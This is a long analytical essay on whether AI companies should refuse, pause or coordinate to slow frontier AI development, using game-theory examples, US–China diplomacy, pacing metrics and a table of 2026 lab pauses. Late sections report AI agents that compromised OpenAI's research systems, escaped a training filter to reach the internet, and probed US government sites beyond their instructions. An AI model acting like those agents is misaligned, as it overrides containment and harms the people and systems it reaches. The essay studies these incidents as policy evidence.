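A junior partner has influence when the stronger side would struggle to replace it, particularly when they disagree. OpenAI could do without $10 million a year, and the Pentagon could find another chatbot. But officials who had called Anthropic a threat were talking to it again within weeks, once it had a model they wanted for cybersecurity.

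It also helps to settle specific terms early. Open Philanthropy listed questions for a review but didn't specify anything OpenAI could do that would stop the payments, so there was never an obvious moment to object. Anthropic's two prohibitions were precise enough that everyone could tell when the Pentagon had rejected them. They would have been more useful if Anthropic could have checked whether the Pentagon was following them while they were in force.

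The weaker partner must be able to afford to leave, and the stronger one must know this. Anthropic could refuse Hegseth because most of its business was outside the government. Carlsmith tries to manage his finances so that he could resign comfortably. A company that needs Gulf money for its next training run is in a weaker position, even if its principles are firm.

None of this helps much if competitors will accept what the junior partner refuses. Hegseth could point to other vendors because at least one was ready to sign. If OpenAI and Google had insisted on the same two limits, he would have had to accept them, make do with weaker models, or try to force one of the companies to supply him.

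## Refusing to make things worse first

When someone refuses to build dangerous AI, a competitor can take over the work, which is the problem Anthropic faced at the Pentagon. Some people think refusal is right anyway, for three different reasons. They may think it would help end the race, distrust the judgement of people who profit from racing, or believe that building such systems is wrong even if someone else would build them. These reasons often appear together, but an answer to one may not answer the others.

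### Racing makes the race harder to stop

In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), Nate Soares of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) describes AI companies' usual excuse for racing, which is that they can't stop the race but can run it more safely than their competitors. If every company reasons this way, each gives the others an excuse to keep racing. A new entrant also adds another party that has to agree to a halt, more data centres to inspect, and more investors and staff who would lose money if a halt happened.

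Soares says he has no confident answer about what is right in such dire circumstances, and he doesn't conclude that Anthropic must stop. But he is confident that anyone who takes on the responsibility of building superintelligence has an even greater responsibility to do everything they can to "change the circumstances". On this view, a company can't just take the race as given and choose its best response to it.

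Soares thinks Anthropic's leaders pass up easy chances to do this. In September 2026, journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans, and by Soares's account Amodei changed the subject. But in the same month Amodei said "We need to slow down" in an interview for CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), and Anthropic has since delayed a training run.

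A company that stopped building AI would provide much stronger evidence of danger than one that issued a warning, because people discount warnings from companies that keep building. A commenter on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* says people very commonly claim that companies talk about extinction because it is good for business.

Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that a company's leaders are seriously alarmed. Alarmed leaders would issue a public warning 60% of the time, and unalarmed ones 40% of the time, since warnings also attract attention. A warning would raise the official's estimate only to 27%. If alarmed leaders would halt development 30% of the time and unalarmed ones 2%, a halt would raise the estimate from 20% to 79%. These numbers are invented, but a halt is stronger evidence than a warning because few companies would give up their main business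 for publicity.

The official would still have learned only that the leaders were alarmed, and they could be wrong. This signal also has its full effect only the first time a company sends it, and afterwards the company will have fewer new findings to report.

Individuals can refuse publicly too. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and issued a warning, which Fortune covered in *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). Before the end of September, Amodei was answering questions about it on television. That is a lot of attention for one resignation, but it doesn't mean the resignation changed policy.

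### The case for an agreed halt

Most people who make the strategic argument want governments to stop everyone. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by MIRI's Technical Governance Team, gives the fullest version of the argument. It distinguishes the ability to halt AI development from the decision to do so. An "Off Switch" is the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that would let countries stop dangerous AI development on demand. A "Halt" is a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI, lasting until the field has justified confidence that it can resume without catastrophe. The team thinks that could take decades.

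The separation is useful because people who disagree about alignment could still agree to build the switch. Governments could use the same monitoring against terrorists, for example. Nobody has to build a more capable AI system to build the switch, so it also avoids the concession that Anthropic's bet requires.

The team compares this path with three others and rates each for four dangers:

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
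|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation, much as today | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Mutual threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are judgements by people who already favoured a halt, and they apply to a halt that works. A failed halt might lead to secret national projects, with the dangers of an arms race and less chance of anyone noticing mistakes. The team admits that its plan is hard to carry out, delays the benefits of AI and isn't a complete strategy, since somebody must eventually decide what comes after. A body able to stop AI research everywhere would also be very powerful, as the medium rating for lock-in suggests, so even this path may involve a concession.

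A halt would be easier to agree on if racing were a bad idea even for selfish governments. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* that it is. They think advocates of racing underestimate the risks, overestimate what the winner would gain, and neglect the alternatives.

Support for some kind of joint restraint grew in the autumn of 2026. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urged governments not to wait for another warning shot. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) described the launch of Team Human, a public movement demanding an international agreement to slow AI down. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reported in his newsletter that about 1,300 AI company employees had asked the American government to help them pace progress. All of them were asking governments to act, rather than asking one company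 to stop alone.

### Stopping alone, stopping first and promising to stop

Alexander opposes a position he calls SURA, which covers only the most demanding kind of refusal. Under the definition Mowshowitz quotes, companies that take alignment seriously must stop even if they expect the race to continue without them. It also says that their employees should quit, including those who work on alignment, and that countries should restrict AI even if their rivals don't.

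Irving thinks this is a strawman and proposes something milder. A frontier company would announce that it had stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments too. It would define the pause to suit its own teams, then work with other companies and governments on a stricter definition. Staff would move to alignment and product work instead of losing their jobs. If the pause didn't lead others to pause, the company would resume training.

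That limits the damage if nobody follows. A company with a two-month lead that stops for three months restarts about a month behind. But rivals who expect it to restart can wait instead of joining, though they would have to do so in public, while governments and their own employees asked why they hadn't joined.

The least demanding request is that a company keep working but say clearly that it would stop if the others did. A commenter on *When AI builds itself*, a publication of the Anthropic Institute, reads Anthropic as already saying that someone should probably stop it if they can stop everyone. Another commenter wants a firmer commitment and suggests that Anthropic sell, for $100 billion, the right to sue it if it breaches or changes its safety policy within five years. Whether or not the proposal is serious, the problem is real, because a company can change a promise that nobody can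 enforce. Zarkesh notes that Anthropic has already removed a commitment to pause alone under certain conditions.

Most of Alexander's objections don't apply to a conditional promise, because it doesn't require a company to give up its lead while others race. Anthropic could make such a promise now without abandoning its bet.

### Who should judge a concession

Even if passing through a worse state could make AI safer, the people carrying out the strategy may be the wrong ones to decide whether it is working. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic as a $1 trillion public company that is losing allies who helped make it. At that value, an employee with 0.001% of the shares would hold $10 million in stock. Soares asks whether getting paid billions of dollars changes the morality of building a technology that threatens everyone. Such pay should certainly make outsiders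 give less weight to the builders' opinion that they are building it safely.

Shortly before Anthropic's shares went on sale, a coalition of public figures complained in a signed statement that the company warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first". *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (Center for AI Safety, 2026) reprints the statement.

A comment on the forum post *Plan 1 and Plan 2* lists ten biases that could push someone towards working within the race, including wanting wealth, wanting status, not wanting to look weird in front of friends, and being unable to do nothing. The commenter thinks that wanting to feel important and in control probably matters more than wanting to be rich. If so, giving up shares would help less than people hope.

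Zarkesh, who used to work at Anthropic, writes that people who see themselves as altruists find it extraordinarily uncomfortable to consider that their work may be harmful, and that it is hard to notice a bias when intelligent, well-meaning colleagues share it. While there, Zarkesh gradually became disturbed by how high the bar seemed to be for any decision that might let Anthropic fall behind. Zarkesh was already having doubts, but recognised the extent of the motivated reasoning only after leaving.

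None of this shows that Anthropic is wrong. A biased person can have a good argument, and critics have biases too. Someone who has given up a career and a lot of money has a strong motive to believe that leaving was right. The list's author also says, in the discussion of *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, that many people who understand the arguments for alignment being very hard sincerely don't find them convincing.

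The argument does give a reason to take certain decisions, such as whether a system is safe enough to train further, away from insiders. But outsiders know less, and most of what they know comes from the company. Zarkesh credits Anthropic with bringing in external evaluators, which should help if the evaluators can publish what they find and don't depend on the company for their next job.

Insiders are more believable when they speak against their own interests. The commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggests that an employee with shares might persuade colleagues more easily by telling them that caution would hurt everyone's equity, including the employee's own. Amodei's call for a slowdown gains some credibility this way, but less than a decision to stop would, because he wants rules that also bind his rivals.

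### George and the weapons laboratory

The moral argument would matter even if companies judged perfectly and a refusal changed nothing. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the classic example in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George has a doctorate in chemistry but can't find work. His health is poor, he has small children, and the family is under strain because his wife has to support them. An older chemist can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons.

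George says he can't accept, because he opposes such weapons. The older man answers that the laboratory will carry on regardless, and that if George refuses, the job will go to another young chemist who has no scruples and will probably pursue the research more zealously.

Utilitarians judge an act by its effects on everyone's wellbeing, so they should tell George to take the job. His family would be better off and the weapons would be developed more slowly. Williams thought many people would wonder whether that could be the right answer. He objected to the idea that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. If that were so, George would have to drop his deepest commitments whenever somebody else's plans made it useful. He would then lose what Williams called his integrity.

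A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, can reply that George's refusal does nothing for the weapons' victims. If the keener chemist's work leads to a thousand extra deaths, George has put his sense of himself ahead of a thousand lives. His distress counts, but it doesn't outweigh those deaths. The consequentialist can also explain why refusing feels right. In real life, people seldom know who would replace them, so a firm habit of refusing such jobs may lead to better results than deciding case by case.

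I find this reply hard to dismiss in George's case, but it transfers badly to a frontier company.

In the story, somebody will fill the one job whether or not George takes it, but a company that enters the race adds a competitor. George could also work slowly, whereas a company that wants influence has to stay among the fastest. The story would match a company's choice better if George founded a second weapons laboratory, hired the best chemists he could find and tried to stay ahead of the first. An individual employee's choice is more like George's in the original story.

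The comparison is unfair to AI developers in one respect, because chemical weapons exist to kill people, while Anthropic hopes to cure diseases and never harm anyone. The moral objection to Anthropic's work is therefore about whether a company may put billions of people at risk without their consent. Mowshowitz is not a deontologist (someone who thinks certain acts are wrong whatever their results), but he agrees that building something that might kill everyone looks wrong by deontological standards.

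Vitalik Buterin reaches a similar conclusion from the golden rule, under which people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. He suspects that in an average conflict both sides have equally good grounds for thinking they are right. A rule that allows any group to race if it trusts itself more than its rivals would allow nearly every group to race.

### Alexander's objections and the replies

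Alexander mainly objects that SURA has no plan if a global pause doesn't come. If the careful companies have stopped by then, the careless ones will build superintelligence, and nobody will be able to carry out Plan C.

Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, makes this case on economic grounds. Monitoring and delays cost money, and a company can afford them only if it has a lead and some market power. If the leaders paused, their competitors would catch up, and everyone would take more risks. (Mechanize, which sponsored the post, is in the AI business, though Decker says his views are independent.) He also thinks AI has no realistic way to kill everyone within the next three years. But if he is right, a company could try a pause of a few months without much danger, since there would be time to recover if it failed.

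Mowshowitz accepts that an extreme version of SURA, fully carried out, would damage Plan C. He doubts that the next resignation or public call to stop would. Such acts can make a pause more likely and the remaining companies more careful. This seems right for capability researchers, whose departure slows the race a little. It is less convincing for people who work on alignment, because the company may carry on at the same speed with less safety work.

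According to Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander thinks SURA makes sense only under some combination of four assumptions: alignment is almost hopeless under race conditions, racing is wrong in itself, racing uses up valuable time, and resignations help bring about a pause. Mowshowitz replies that there could be other good reasons for it. Even Amodei now believes that extra months are valuable, which supports the assumption about time.

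Alexander also claims that SURA reduces the chance of a global pause. This could happen if the people most sympathetic to a pause quit the companies, leaving governments to negotiate with those who remain. But officials may pay more attention to someone who has resigned. Coxon's case slightly favours the second possibility, though a single case is weak evidence.

Alexander expects a pause to fail, and so wants people to protect Plan C while they campaign. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* starts from similar uncertainty but reaches a different conclusion about where to put effort. At the time of writing, far more money was going into making a race go well than into stopping it by agreement, so even people with more hope for the first approach might achieve more by funding the second.

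In a reply that Pace quotes, Alexander compares SURA to telling good people to desert the Ukrainian army because war is evil, or telling one country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. He also supports the Democrats as the lesser of two evils, and stays on Twitter so that bad people won't dominate it.

Pace answers with analogies in which the lesser evil is also deadly. In one, firing more than 100 nuclear weapons would end all human life. One country is secretly building enough to threaten this, and another builds its own stockpile to get there first. In the other, a social network is so addictive that its users are dying, and some people launch an equally dangerous rival, planning to fix it once everyone has joined. Pace has found a real flaw in Alexander's comparisons, since a company that wins the AI race could be killed by its own product, whereas a Ukrainian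 victory wouldn't endanger Ukraine.

But in the nuclear example, Pace asks what a powerful country should do after it has stopped the first offender, while Alexander asks what to do when nobody can stop them. The social network example is a fairer test because it also has no authority that can step in. The answer there depends on whether the rival's owners could make it safe in time.

### Which disagreements are about facts

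Much of this dispute is factual. People disagree about whether rivals would slow down if a leader stopped, whether the company that took its place would be more careless, whether alignment can succeed in the last weeks of a race, and whether public refusals influence governments. How much to trust insiders is also partly a factual question, but an awkward one, because the people with the most relevant information are those whose judgement is in doubt.

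Some of the disagreement is moral, so it would remain even if everyone accepted the same numbers, and no experiment could settle it. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% if a careful company stays out of AI development, all of it due to others. If the company joins, the total falls to 18%, but its own systems account for 10 of those points. Someone who counts only results would call this an improvement of two points, or 160 million lives on average in a world of eight billion people. But the company would also be imposing a 10% risk on everyone, which is unacceptable to someone who thinks it wrong to expose people to a serious risk of death without their consent.

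The ethical disagreement matters most when the benefit of joining is small. Many people who believe in moral constraints would make an exception if joining cut the total risk from 20% to 2%, and a consequentialist would also refuse to join if it raised the risk to 22%. A temporary pause like the one Irving proposes would give some evidence about which case is closer to the truth, because it would show whether anyone follows.

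## Is a direct route through cooperation available?

If one AI developer holds back, whether its rivals follow depends on what they want and what they expect. If they would also prefer to hold back, there may be a direct route in which everyone slows down together and nobody has to build more dangerous systems first to gain influence or a lead. If they would race regardless, the case for going through a temporarily worse state is much stronger.

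### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

People often compare the AI race to the prisoner's dilemma, in which police question two suspects separately. If both stay silent, each gets one year in prison. If only one talks, that one goes free and the other gets three years. If both talk, each gets two years. Talking is better for each suspect whatever the other does, so both talk and end up worse off than if both had stayed silent.

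The stag hunt gives more reason for hope. Two hunters can catch a stag together, or each can catch a hare alone. Half a stag is better than a hare, so a hunter who expects the other to wait for the stag will wait too, while one who expects the other to chase hares should do the same. Both outcomes are stable, and which one the hunters get depends on what they expect of each other.

Carlsmith thinks AI may be closer to a stag hunt, because extinction is as bad for the winner of a race as for the loser. In his example, if your country builds superintelligence first, there is a 50% chance of extinction and a 50% chance of a world order on your terms. If your rival builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60%, and the world order is on the rival's terms if humanity survives. If both hold back, the chance of extinction falls to 10%, and the resulting order is somewhere between the two.

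What you should do then depends on how much you value each outcome. Suppose your own order is worth 1 to you, a shared order 0.7, your rival's order 0.4 and extinction 0. Suppose also that whoever rushes against a restrained rival wins, and that you win if both rush. These values are invented. They give you the following expected results:

| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 |
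| You rush | 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 |

If your rival holds back, you do better by holding back too, which is never true in a prisoner's dilemma. But if your rival rushes, restraint costs you two-thirds of what you would have had. Write *q* for the chance that your rival rushes. Restraint pays when

0.63 × (1 − *q*) + 0.16 × *q* > 0.50,

which means that *q* has to be below 0.13 / 0.47, or about 28%. Mutual restraint cuts the risk of extinction by four-fifths compared with winning the race, and you would still need to be at least 72% sure of your rival before trying it.

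The threshold moves a lot when the assumptions change:

| Change to the example | Restraint pays if the rival's chance of rushing is below |
|---|---|
| None | 28% |
| Your rival's project is as safe as yours (50% risk) | 30% |
| Each side has an even chance of winning if both rush | 43% |
| A shared order is worth 0.9 to you | 48% |
| A shared order is worth 0.5 to you | Restraint never pays |
| Mutual restraint cuts the risk only to 25% | 7% |
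| Your own project has a 30% risk | Restraint never pays |

The last row counts against the hope that fear of extinction will be enough. If mutual restraint carries Carlsmith's 10% risk, a government that puts the risk from its own project below 37% would rush even if certain that its rival would hold back. If it put that risk at 20%, it would have to value a shared order at nearly 0.9 before restraint made sense. If a shared order is worth only 0.5 and the race is even, the example becomes a true prisoner's dilemma. Whether cooperation is stable therefore depends on politics as well as on how dangerous the technology is.

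Carlsmith also describes a more favourable case, in which holding back is right even against a rival that rushes. If both countries finish their projects and each project could independently cause extinction, the chance of surviving both is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. If the survivors share power, your expected result is 0.14, slightly worse than the 0.16 you would get by letting your rival go ahead alone. Both games are a poor fit for a country whose leaders don't believe in the danger. Carlsmith warns that such a country may rush regardless, and wouldn't even want an agreement under which everyone slows down.

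### How the fear of a race can start one

Suppose your rival's beliefs mirror yours, so it thinks its own project is safer and would win. It then has the same 28% threshold. If each of you puts the other's chance of rushing at 20%, you both hold back. Then one government announces a huge data centre, and the other raises its estimate to 30% and starts rushing. The first government sees this and rushes too. Both will say afterwards that they were right to be suspicious, although neither wanted to race.

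(If your rival agreed that you would win, it would gain nothing by racing, since it would live under your order or die from your mistake either way. A race needs at least two sides that think they can win it.)

Carlsmith concludes that assuming the other side will defect can cause it to defect, and that credible signs of willingness to cooperate can make cooperation more likely. A sign is credible only if someone planning to race would be unlikely to send it. Such a person could praise cooperation without giving anything up, so it matters what the efforts of autumn 2026 required anyone to do.

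### What the companies and the White House agreed

On 12 September, Amodei published his call to pace the frontier. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the heads of three rival developers backed the idea within nine hours. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", Sam Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work. The four biggest American developers had now all endorsed a slower pace, though three of them had made no commitments.

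Amodei committed Anthropic to one of his three steps, which is to give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. The other two steps need other people's consent. Companies in democracies would agree on standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He adds that some useful kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support. Competition law is one obstacle, since it generally stops rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

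David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know that the announcement was a bid for favourable regulation or an election stunt. His dare is a fair test of sincerity but a poor test of whether cooperation can work, because a company that would gladly slow down alongside its rivals may still refuse to do so alone. This is like a stag hunt, in which a hunter will wait for the stag only if others do too.

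Outside evaluators can get access to a developer and still be unable to publish much of the evidence behind their conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, could publish its main conclusions about risk and say where Anthropic had removed material. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. This is a reasonable worry, but a rival deciding whether to hold back then has to take METR's word for what it saw. OpenAI might accept that, but the Chinese government has much less reason to.

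The White House accord calls for more of this kind of checking. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the one-page document on 29 September. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as deliberately light. It calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding". *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) points out that it is not legally binding, although it refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. None of the reported terms limits how fast a company may advance. A company could keep every promise in the accord and still race as hard as before, so signing reveals little about its willingness to slow down. Amodei signed but told reporters that the accord was only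 a start.

### What the United States and China agreed

After a summit in Washington in late September, the American and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The two statements in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are almost identical, but the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. In *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, Wu (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought such working groups could stop problems from escalating.

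The governments committed to talking again in November and to setting up the channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported in the middle of that month that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents it would cover, or what a government should do after receiving an alert. Without shared criteria, a technical accident could still be mistaken for an attack. A working channel would make that mistake less likely, but it wouldn't slow AI development.

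Other signals from Washington suggested less interest in cooperation. On 2 October, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported the president's position in its headline. When the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules for AI while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Three days earlier, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres.

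The Shenzhen meeting did produce one substantive agreement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that both sides had agreed not to launch any major military operation without human involvement. In the same interview, he said American companies had to keep their technological lead.

There is a case for each American move, and chip controls in particular may buy time. But if officials in Beijing used the threshold from the example, they would find it hard to put the chance of an American race below 28%. Xi's call for coordination isn't strong evidence of Chinese restraint either, because a country that is behind gains when the country ahead slows down, whether or not it intends to slow down too.

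### What the companies would measure

An agreement to slow down must specify what it limits. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reported that Altman had explained three proposals to his staff, and predicted that OpenAI would soon find it hard to get every frontier developer to agree.

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based on log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which he expects powerful new abilities to appear at about 0.68 to 0.70. If he uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a model at that level is on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Developers would commit to stopping at a shared limit until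 they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific milestone.

Davidmanheim objects that the companies' figures aren't comparable, because Anthropic's models split text into more tokens. Suppose two models each give the right word a one in sixteen chance. If the first treats the word as one token, its loss on that word is 2.8. If the second splits the word into two tokens, its loss averages 1.4 per token, so it looks much closer to the limit without being any better. Measuring loss per character on the same texts would fix this.

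Cheating on a perplexity limit is harder to fix. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that someone could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly and so appear weaker than it was. They think the limit would help, but less than other pacing proposals.

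Kaplan (2026) wrote Anthropic's response, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit. Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems, so a company could stop at the agreed loss and still make its models more capable.

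Anthropic had already suggested other measures in September, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which tracks how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These measures relate more directly to what Kaplan most wants to prevent, which is recursive self-improvement without human oversight. They are also harder for a rival to check. A rival with a copy of a model could measure its loss, but would need access to the company to see how much of the research AI is doing.

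Neither company has committed to stopping at any particular number. Still, the exchange is a small example of how trust might grow. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki acknowledging that publishing OpenAI's figures gives competitors a clearer picture of where it stands. About two weeks later, Kaplan published Anthropic's curve, saying he was responding in kind. OpenAI gave up something of value and its closest rival did the same, which is better evidence of a stag hunt than endorsements are.

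### The need to lead

Zarkesh claims that Anthropic cites distrust of its rivals to justify pushing ahead, and that it is very reluctant to fall behind them. If this is right, Anthropic's need to lead is itself an obstacle to cooperation.

In the stag hunt example, a company that needs to distrust its rivals will tend to overestimate the chance that they rush. It will also put a low value on any outcome it doesn't lead, and once it values a shared order at less than about 0.56, it will rush even against a rival it trusts completely. Both judgments seem realistic to the company, but its rivals see that it won't give up first place and adjust their own estimates.

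The distrust may be justified, because anyone could reasonably worry about OpenAI's safety practices after the incident with Hugging Face. But Zarkesh's argument is a good reason for Anthropic to let someone else estimate how its rivals would respond to an offer.

### A Chinese lead and a cheating rival

For defenders of the lead, the most important rival is China. Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies are ahead of projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, because slowing more would let those projects pull ahead. He expects those projects to run alignment risks that American companies are working to prevent. Even if the projects avoided an alignment failure, he says, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

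Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the rest of the argument vague. A country can lead on benchmarks and trail in robotics, manufacturing or cyber defence. A better model doesn't produce drones without factories, minerals and trained engineers. A lead matters when a specific gap changes what one side can do to the other, and for how long.

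Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by fearing that AI will escape human control while assuming that Chinese AI will obey Beijing. That is only partly fair, since Amodei covers both possibilities. His argument is weaker when he contrasts careless Chinese projects with careful American ones, because the incident that alarmed him most happened at an American company. In the example, though, making the rival's project as safe as your own moves the threshold only from 28% to 30%, while raising the value of the rival's order from 0.4 to 0.7 moves it to 37%. Much of the disagreement about China is therefore about how bad a Chinese-led world would be, which better alignment research won't answer.

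Bauschard also cites FP Analytics, which warned in a 2025 report that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort if it thought American companies were close to human-level AI.

Amodei's limit assumes that China doesn't slow down at all. If China slowed down too, the United States could slow by more than its lead without falling behind, so the serious worry is that China would promise to slow down and then cheat. Inspections are the obvious remedy, and Plan A relies on them. Suppose inspections would catch a cheating rival half the time, early enough for the other side to restart and still win the race. Restraint is then the better choice if the chance of cheating is below 43%, compared with 28% if cheating would never be caught. If inspections would catch it four times in five, the threshold is 66%.

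A lead gives inspectors more time to detect cheating before the cheater catches up. Inspectors who take six months to notice are fast enough for a country that is a year ahead, but too slow for one that is two months ahead. This is a good argument for having a lead when an agreement begins, but a weaker one for extending the lead first, since each extra month also makes the other side more afraid of what the leader will do with it.

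### What would settle the question

American companies could test cooperation fairly simply. They could name a limit, ask the government for legal cover, and let evaluators announce publicly whether each company had stopped there. If one company reached the limit and stopped, and the others did the same, cooperation would have worked in the easier, domestic case. Carlsmith is comparatively optimistic about rules within a country, because resolving this kind of problem between private companies is one of the main purposes of government. No comparable authority exists to resolve it between the United States and China.

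The incident channel between the two countries could provide early evidence. A government that used it to report its own embarrassing accident before the other side found out would be sharing information that a government determined to race would withhold. Evidence about what Chinese leaders believe would help even more, since the example depends on both sides thinking that their own projects are very dangerous. A decision to stop a promising Chinese project on safety grounds would be much stronger evidence of that belief than speeches about keeping AI under human control.

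The most informative test of whether cooperation is available would be a US offer to China of limits on AI, with inspections on both sides. As long as Washington opposes global rules, nobody will find out whether Beijing would accept such an offer. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. If China refused reciprocal inspections on reasonable terms, defenders of passing through a temporarily worse state would have evidence that cooperation is unavailable, which they currently have to assume.

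## What AI companies have done with their lead

The American and Chinese governments have not agreed on any limit to AI development, but in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each voluntarily stopped some of their own work for a while. When employees of frontier companies, including Amodei, asked the US government in July to help pace AI, one criticism was that the industry could in theory stop this work by itself. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) found merit in this criticism.

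| Company and date | Trigger | What stopped | How long | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022–23 | Doubts about a new training method | Release of the first Claude | About 6 months | No figure |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Mythos's skill at hacking | General release | About 2 months | No figure |
| OpenAI, 20 July 2026 | Agents compromised its research systems | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for release | 2 weeks, but over 5 for the largest run | "Great cost", no figure |
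| OpenAI, 7 August 2026 | Signs that its Astra model was dangerously good at hacking | Astra work outside the most secure systems | Until each project met the new rules | 59.2% less computing power for Astra-class models in a week |
| OpenAI, 25 September 2026 | An agent in training reached the internet | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | About 4 weeks | A competitive cost, no figure |
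| Anthropic, November 2026 | No incident | Pretraining of its next model | At least 6 weeks | Over 100 technical staff moved to safety work |

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's first pause followed the incident with Hugging Face. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research systems, the company shut down a service that its training runs relied on, then restored it with tighter restrictions. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold when the paper was published. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted that run on 28 August, 39 days after the shutdown.

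Nobody outside OpenAI knows what the pause cost. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) gives the only public figure, experts' estimate of $4 million to $15 million for the computing used to investigate the hack, which doesn't include the cost of the pause itself.

The safeguards that came out of the pause may slow OpenAI's work more than the pause did. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring needs about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. If both share the same chips, monitoring takes up a sixth of them. That loses as much computing time as stopping the monitored work for two months every year, and the loss continues after training resumes.

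The safeguards OpenAI upgraded after the Hugging Face attack soon proved insufficient, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. On 20 September, an agent in a training run found a gap in the filter that kept it offline and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's safety case had assumed that the model couldn't get onto the live internet, and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. OpenAI stopped the run, then decided to halt "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models (quoted in IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026).

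OpenAI began the wider halt on 25 September, hours after disclosing that it was reviewing other incidents, in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. The company said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to "hit pause" again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). By 23 October it had resumed training with internet access barred, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

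These pauses came after incidents, and even a company with no interest in the long-term risks of AI would have legal and commercial reasons to stop agents that attack other people's computers. OpenAI did go further than it had to in September, when it stopped much more than the run that had gone wrong. The pauses are decent evidence that OpenAI will stop when something has visibly failed. But they are little evidence that it would burn a lead, which would require stopping because of a danger that hasn't yet caused an incident, perhaps while its models are passing every test.

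### Where the computing power went

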